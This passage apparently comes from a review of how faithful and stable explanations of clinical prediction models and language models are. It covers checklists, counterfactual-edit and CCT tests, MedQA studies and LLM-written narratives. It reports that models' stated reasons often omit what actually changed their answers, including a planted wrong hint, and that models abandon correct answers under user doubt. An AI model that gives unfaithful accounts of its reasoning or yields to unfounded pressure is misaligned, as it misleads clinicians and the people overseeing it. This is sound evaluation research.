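Two years later, members of the same Australian group turned their criteria into a 14-item checklist for researchers who develop or evaluate explanations of clinical models (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2025, *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*). They drew on a qualitative study of clinicians and on earlier research. They call the checklist provisional and hope that a standard version will come from a Delphi panel, in which experts answer repeated rounds of questions until they approach agreement.

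The checklist begins with the purpose of the explanation. Clinicians then use four-point scales to rate the explanation's relevance, coherence with their own reasoning and actionability. Brankovic and colleagues advise against adding these ratings into one score, because an explanation can be coherent but offer nothing to act on. They also recommend asking several experts, since their reasoning can differ.

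Further items cover the explanation's correctness, confidence and consistency, and whether it captures causes. Others cover how researchers used explanations to look for bias and to find out why the model fails. The checklist rightly separates coherence from correctness, because an explanation can agree with a doctor's reasoning and still name the wrong vital sign. But it defines correctness as agreement with a known answer, such as the recorded trigger of an alert. No item directly covers whether the explanation reflects what the model used, so a research team could complete all 14 items and still miss an unfaithful explanation that happened to match most of the triggers.

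The consistency item covers whether identical inputs lead to consistent explanations and how much the explanations depend on the model's design. It does not cover whether the explanation changes when the prediction does, so a constant explanation would pass. An item on narrative reasoning is more relevant because it involves looking for links between explanations and the patient's course over time, but the checklist includes no measure of whether the two change together. Researchers could fill this gap by reporting, for pairs of predictions in the same patient, how much the predicted risk changed, how much the explanation changed, and how much the explanation varies when nothing has changed.

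Brankovic and colleagues recommend that displays for clinicians show only highly relevant and actionable variables, and leave out items such as length of stay or offer them as optional context. A shorter list is easier to use, but it may not explain the score. If the predicted risk rose from 30% to 40% and a longer stay accounted for eight of the ten points, a display without length of stay would account for only two, and a doctor might search the vital signs for a deterioration that had not happened. This could happen often, because with XGBoost and SHAP, an administrative feature ranked first in 37% of correctly predicted alerts. Showing the hidden contributions as a single total, labelled "other factors", would keep the list short and still account for the whole change.

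The checklist also suggests combining several explainers, for instance by majority vote, to reduce disagreement. This may make the displayed explanations more stable, but the methods measure somewhat different things. If two of three explainers highlight a measurement that is only correlated with the one the model used, the vote will consistently select the wrong measurement, even if the third explainer highlights the right one.

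### Whether better explanations lead to better decisions

All these tests assume that doctors decide better with a good explanation than with a bad one. There is more evidence about trust than about decisions. Brankovic and colleagues cite a survey in which physicians considering a hypothetical case trusted predictions more when they came with explanations. They point out that the survey assumed the explanations were consistent.

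Brankovic and colleagues report in the checklist that explanations which match clinicians' reasoning increase trust, which fits the interviews by Rahman and colleagues. More trust is an improvement only when the prediction is correct. A plausible explanation can accompany a wrong prediction and may persuade a doctor to accept a mistake they would otherwise have caught. The checklist cites recent studies in which explanations made decisions worse or misled clinicians.

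Brankovic and colleagues are more hopeful about imperfect explanations. They argue that a suggestion that is right only half the time could still help a clinician who knows little about the patient, and that a confident clinician could treat it like any alternative diagnosis. This is reasonable if checking a wrong suggestion is quick and harmless, but less convincing if a doctor follows the suggestion and examines a patient's blood pressure while their oxygen level is falling. The study measured how often explanations matched the alerts, but not how clinicians used the explanations.

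None of this work compares stable explanations with unstable ones and then measures clinicians' decisions. Brown and colleagues came closest, but they compared types of explanation, and the revised rankings they recorded were not necessarily better decisions. The claim that stable and responsive explanations improve care is therefore still an assumption.

A direct trial would show clinicians several successive predictions for the same patients and vary only the explanations. One group would see explanations that follow the model as its predictions change, another would see the first explanation repeated each time, and a third would see explanations with added random variation. Some predictions would have to be wrong, because a misleading explanation does most damage when it makes a clinician accept an error. The researchers would then count how often clinicians made the right decision, such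 as whether to call for help or which organ system to examine.

Such a trial would need about 1,250 independent decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 70% to 75% correct decisions, at the usual 5% false-alarm rate. The actual number would be higher because decisions by the same clinician tend to be similar. The study by Brown and colleagues had only 195 case reviews. A smaller trial could still detect large effects, for example if a frozen explanation led doctors to overlook a new problem in a fifth of patients.

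## Written explanations from language models

Language models can give the reasons for a prediction in ordinary sentences. Some explain their own predictions, like the model in TRIAGE that wrote out the evidence for survival and for death. Others turn the attributions of a separate risk model into a short report. Researchers check which facts these explanations mention, because there are no numbers to compare and the wording can differ each time.

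### Changing one fact in the case

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) introduced the counterfactual-edit test in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*. They add a few words to a case and run the model again. If the prediction changes, they check whether the new explanation mentions any of the added words. If it doesn't, they count the explanation as unfaithful because it leaves out the words that changed the prediction.

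One of their examples asks how two sentences relate. The first describes a man in a black suit playing in an orchestra, and the second is "A tall person in a suit." The model answered "neutral", meaning that the first sentence neither confirms nor rules out the second. When the researchers changed "suit" to "blue suit", the answer sensibly became "contradiction". But the model's explanation was that a man is not a tall person, and it didn't mention the colour.

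The researchers trained a second network to find such words, and tried random adjectives and adverbs. For T5-base, a small language model, these searches found a word that changed the prediction but was not mentioned in the explanation in 31% to 59% of cases, depending on the dataset and the training set-up. Like the optimised radiographs, these edits came from a search for failures. Atanasova and colleagues warn that the percentages are not an overall rate of unfaithfulness.

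*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) identifies two weaknesses in the test. An explanation that repeats the whole input always passes, because it always contains the added words. The test also ignores any shift that leaves the top answer the same, so it counts an edit that moves a probability from 49% to 51% but not one that moves it from 1% to 49%.

Their correlational counterfactual test (CCT) measures the size of each shift, $T$, as half the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of all the possible answers. For a yes-or-no prediction, this is simply the change in risk. The test then correlates the shift with whether the new explanation mentions the edit:

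$$\text{CCT} = \frac{\bar{T}_{\text{mentioned}} - \bar{T}_{\text{omitted}}}{s_T}\,\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

The two averages are the mean shifts for the edits that the explanation mentions and for those it omits. $s_T$ is the standard deviation of all the shifts, and $q$ is the share of edits mentioned.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a language model gives a patient a 45% risk of deteriorating and answers "yes" above 50%. Researchers add one fact at a time to the original note:

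| Added fact | New risk | Shift | Answer changes | Explanation mentions it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen saturation is 84% | 85% | 0.40 | Yes | Yes |
| Blood pressure has returned to normal | 15% | 0.30 | No | No |
| Patient has a mild cough | 55% | 0.10 | Yes | Yes |
| Patient wears glasses | 45% | 0 | No | No |

The explanation passes the original test because it mentions both facts that changed the answer. But it omits the recovery in blood pressure, which lowered the risk by 30 percentage points. The average shift is 0.25 for the mentioned facts and 0.15 for the others, and the standard deviation is 0.158, so the CCT is only 0.32. If the explanation had mentioned blood pressure instead of the cough, the CCT would have been 0.95.

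The CCT is the written counterpart of the prediction–saliency correlation for radiographs, except that it checks whether the explanation mentions the edit, not how much the explanation changes. Editing one fact at a time also avoids the problem of offsetting changes. In the two-input hospital model, replacing low saturation with low blood pressure doesn't change the predicted risk, but each change alone does, so a good explanation should mention each of them.

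Siegel and colleagues applied both tests to three sizes of Llama 2, an open language model. The models did best on the original test when answering a set of common-sense questions, where their explanations omitted 24% to 32% of the edits that changed the answer. Their CCT scores on the same questions were below 0.09, because the explanations repeated large parts of the question and mentioned unimportant words almost as often as important ones.

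Many commercial models do not reveal their probabilities. A follow-up, *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025), therefore records only whether the answer changed, not the size of the shift. Across 75 models, this simpler score accounted for 92% of the variation in the CCT. It can still mislead in a single case, such as the invented example, where it would be a perfect 1. Larger models were generally more faithful, but the correlation also depended on how long the explanations were and how rarely the edits changed an answer.

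### Facts that change a medical answer

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, edited whole facts that were already in the case, which is closer to changing a patient's condition than adding "blue" to a sentence. They tested three models on 30 questions that describe a patient, taken from MedQA, a collection of US medical licensing exam questions.

For each question, a helper model listed the facts, such as vital signs or symptoms, and rewrote the case with one of them removed. The researchers collected 50 responses to each version. They measured a fact's effect by how much the distribution of answers changed, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and compared this effect with how often the explanations implied that the fact mattered. Causal concept faithfulness is the correlation between the two. Because each question had few facts, they used a statistical model that pools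 information across questions.

| Model | Faithfulness on MedQA | 90% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.50 | 0.18–0.77 |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 0.05–0.65 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.30 | 0.01–0.59 |

The intervals overlap too much to show that the older model was more faithful. They do suggest that the link between what changed the answers and what the explanations mentioned was moderate at best.

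One question asks for the best long-term treatment for a 19-year-old woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice, insists that she is fat, and refuses fluids and meals. Her mental status on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers, at 0.32, but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07. A doctor who relied on those explanations would have looked to changes in her vital signs, rather than her mental status, as a reason to reconsider the answer.

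The edit may explain some of this. The case describes her as alert, oriented and anorexic in one sentence, so removing her mental status could also have removed the word "anorexic", the strongest clue to her diagnosis. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method sometimes fails when facts are linked.

### Newer models and the problem of chance

Several 2026 studies removed facts or reasoning steps one at a time to see whether the model's answer changed. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 MedQA questions. Only about 10% of the stated reasoning steps changed the answer when removed. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) asked six models, most of them open, to name the clinical concepts behind each answer. Removing a concept from the question changed the answer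 23.3% of the time.

These low figures don't show that the remaining reasons were invented. Suppose the two-input hospital model sounds an alarm at a risk of 30%, and a patient has low saturation and low blood pressure. Removing either problem lowers the risk from 90% to 40%, so the alarm stays on. The test would count both reasons as unnecessary, although together they are the whole reason for the alarm. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) makes the same objection to the study by Afolabi and colleagues, arguing that removing one step cannot distinguish an unnecessary step from a redundant one.

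Chance shifts the figures in the opposite direction. Bolla and colleagues also asked each unchanged question ten times. On average across the six models, about 88% of runs gave the same answer, so two runs of the same question would disagree at least 12% of the time. If the removal test used the same random settings, around half of the 23.3% could have come from chance. In the paper's worked example, two of the three concepts that counted as necessary were DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism. Both look like the model's conclusions rather than findings in the case, so it is unclear what the researchers removed.

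Chance may also partly explain the more surprising finding that models with more consistent answers had less faithful explanations (a correlation of −0.47). A model that answers inconsistently can change its answer even when no fact has been removed. Still, Bolla and colleagues are right that a consistent answer is not evidence that the explanation is faithful.

The same doubt applies to *Beyond Accuracy* (Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026), which used the same six models. Adding a sentence about the patient's race and sex changed the answer in 20.3% of comparisons, only about eight percentage points above the 12% minimum expected from chance. The added sentence also gave a default age of 45 when the case didn't open with an age, even if the patient was a newborn.

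Afolabi and colleagues found clearer evidence by adding a hint that named a wrong option as the correct answer. The models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time, although they had answered 86% to 92% of the questions correctly without a hint. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it in about half of these cases. The answer changed even though the patient's condition did not, and the explanation usually omitted the reason. A colleague's mistaken guess in a patient's notes might have a similar effect.

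### Predicting the answer for a changed patient

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) criticise tests that change one fact at a time for missing how facts interact. They ask whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's answer for a similar case, which is close to how a doctor might use the explanation.

They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on real records about subjects such as heart disease, diabetes and breast cancer. A model gave a prediction and an explanation for one record. Five other language models then predicted its answer for a second record that differed in at most two features, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

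$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, for example, it achieves a third of the possible 30-point gain. The actual scores ranged from 11% to 37%, and diabetes had the highest average of any dataset, at 43%. These results are more encouraging than those for SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which did little better than guessing when Bilodeau and colleagues used them to predict a model's response. However, the two tasks differ, so the results aren't directly comparable.

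Much of the benefit did not depend on the model explaining itself. When Mayne and colleagues replaced a model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, 88% to 95% of the gain remained, depending on the model family. For the GPT-5 family, the score fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. The second model had no access to how the first had reached its answer, so a sensible account of the case may be enough to predict what another sensible model will do.

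Some failures were also much worse than the average suggests. For about 6% to 15% of the pairs, depending on the model, all five predictors got the second answer wrong after reading the explanation. A doctor who read such an explanation could be confidently wrong about how the model would respond to a change in the patient's condition.

### When the user expresses doubt

An explanation can change during a conversation even when the patient's case stays the same. *A Pilot Study on Doubt Robustness of LLMs in Clinical Prediction Explanation*, a 2026 study, asked language models to explain predictions of death in hospital for patients in MIMIC-III and to indicate whether they agreed. When a follow-up message expressed doubt, models trained to follow instructions frequently reversed their position. Models trained for longer reasoning were more stable, but their stability was still limited.

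A doctor's doubt can justify checking a prediction, but it adds no measurement to the patient's record. The risk score and the reasons for it stay the same, so a faithful explanation should too. An explanation that reverses in response to doubt therefore fails the consistency criterion from Toronto, just when a doctor who disagrees with the model most needs the explanation.

The pilot also found that the language models relied heavily on "model outputs" rather than the true outcomes, and treated this as a loss of faithfulness. If those outputs are the risk predictions, this criticism seems mistaken, because an explanation should follow the prediction and not the outcome.

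Models also reverse their answers under pressure outside this task, at very different rates. *Certainty robustness* (2026) used non-clinical questions to test how models responded when a user told them they were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned 93 of its 131 correct answers, GPT-5.2 abandoned 30 of 133, and Gemini 3 Pro abandoned 14 of 169. GPT-5.2 was less stable when the user implied doubt than when the user contradicted it outright. *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) found that in clinical conversations, models that were good at the initial diagnosis could still give it up under escalating pressure.

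Xiao and colleagues nearly eliminated these changes by training models to resist pressure that came without evidence. This is useful only if the models still change their diagnosis when the evidence changes. A model that never changed its diagnosis would get a perfect score on a test that included only challenges without evidence. A fair test would also include challenges that bring new facts, such as a new lactate result. It would count it as a mistake to change the diagnosis without evidence or to keep it when new facts warrant a change.

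### Thirty narratives for the same patient

Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026), in *NEURON*, describe a system that predicts whether intensive-care patients with acute heart failure will die in hospital. A separate language model receives the SHAP values for a prediction, along with the patient's readings, clinical notes and reference material, and writes a narrative for the doctor.

The researchers generated the narrative 30 times and compared the factors that each version mentioned. For every pair of narratives they calculated

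$$\text{stability} = \frac{1 + \cos(m_i, m_j)}{2}$$

where $m_i$ is a list of ones and zeros marking which factors narrative $i$ mentions. Two narratives that each mention five factors and share four have a cosine of 0.8 and a stability of 0.9. With no factors in common they would still get 0.5, so the scale is generous. Even so, the average was 1.000, which means that the narratives mentioned practically the same factors every time.

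This shows repeatability, because the researchers kept the SHAP values, the patient's data and the retrieved evidence the same in all 30 runs. Repeatability is useful for monitoring because, if the writing step adds almost no variation, a doctor who sees a new factor in the next narrative can be fairly sure that something in the input changed. But the patient never changed in this test, and a system that mentioned the same 18 clinical measurements for every patient would also get 1.000, so the test cannot show whether the narrative would change when the patient does.

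The design makes a high score likely because ordinary program code, not the language model, prepared the sections on the main SHAP values and the patient's readings, and the system checked that the narrative covered every important factor. The paper also reports a stability of 0.971 for SHAP, but the two figures aren't comparable because the researchers recalculated the SHAP values for each SHAP run, while every narrative started from the same values.

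The factors mentioned in the narratives accounted for 94.2% of the total size of the main SHAP attributions. A narrative that mentioned every factor would score 100%, the same loophole that Siegel and colleagues found in the original edit test. A stricter score, which required the factor's name, its value and the right direction of its effect, averaged 0.718. Some of the errors may not have come from the language model, because the researchers graded the narratives against recalculated SHAP values, not the ones it had received.

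A second language model rated the narratives well above a plain text version of the SHAP values for plausibility (0.852 against 0.707) and usefulness (0.823 against 0.502). The faithfulness ratings were almost equal (0.761 against 0.753). The narratives were apparently easier to understand but not a better account of the prediction. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also found that a smaller language model sometimes wrongly described patients as receiving the heart drugs dobutamine and dopamine. In a series of narratives, an error like that could look like the start of a new treatment.

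To test responsiveness, researchers would have to change the patient's data, recalculate the SHAP values and generate the narrative again. When the patient in the two-input model goes from low saturation to low blood pressure, the narrative should mention blood pressure instead of saturation as a reason for the risk. If each narrative mentioned only one factor and the factors were different, the stability score would drop to 0.5, which would be the correct result. A list of the factors mentioned would still not show a change in how much a factor mattered, because both narratives could mention it.
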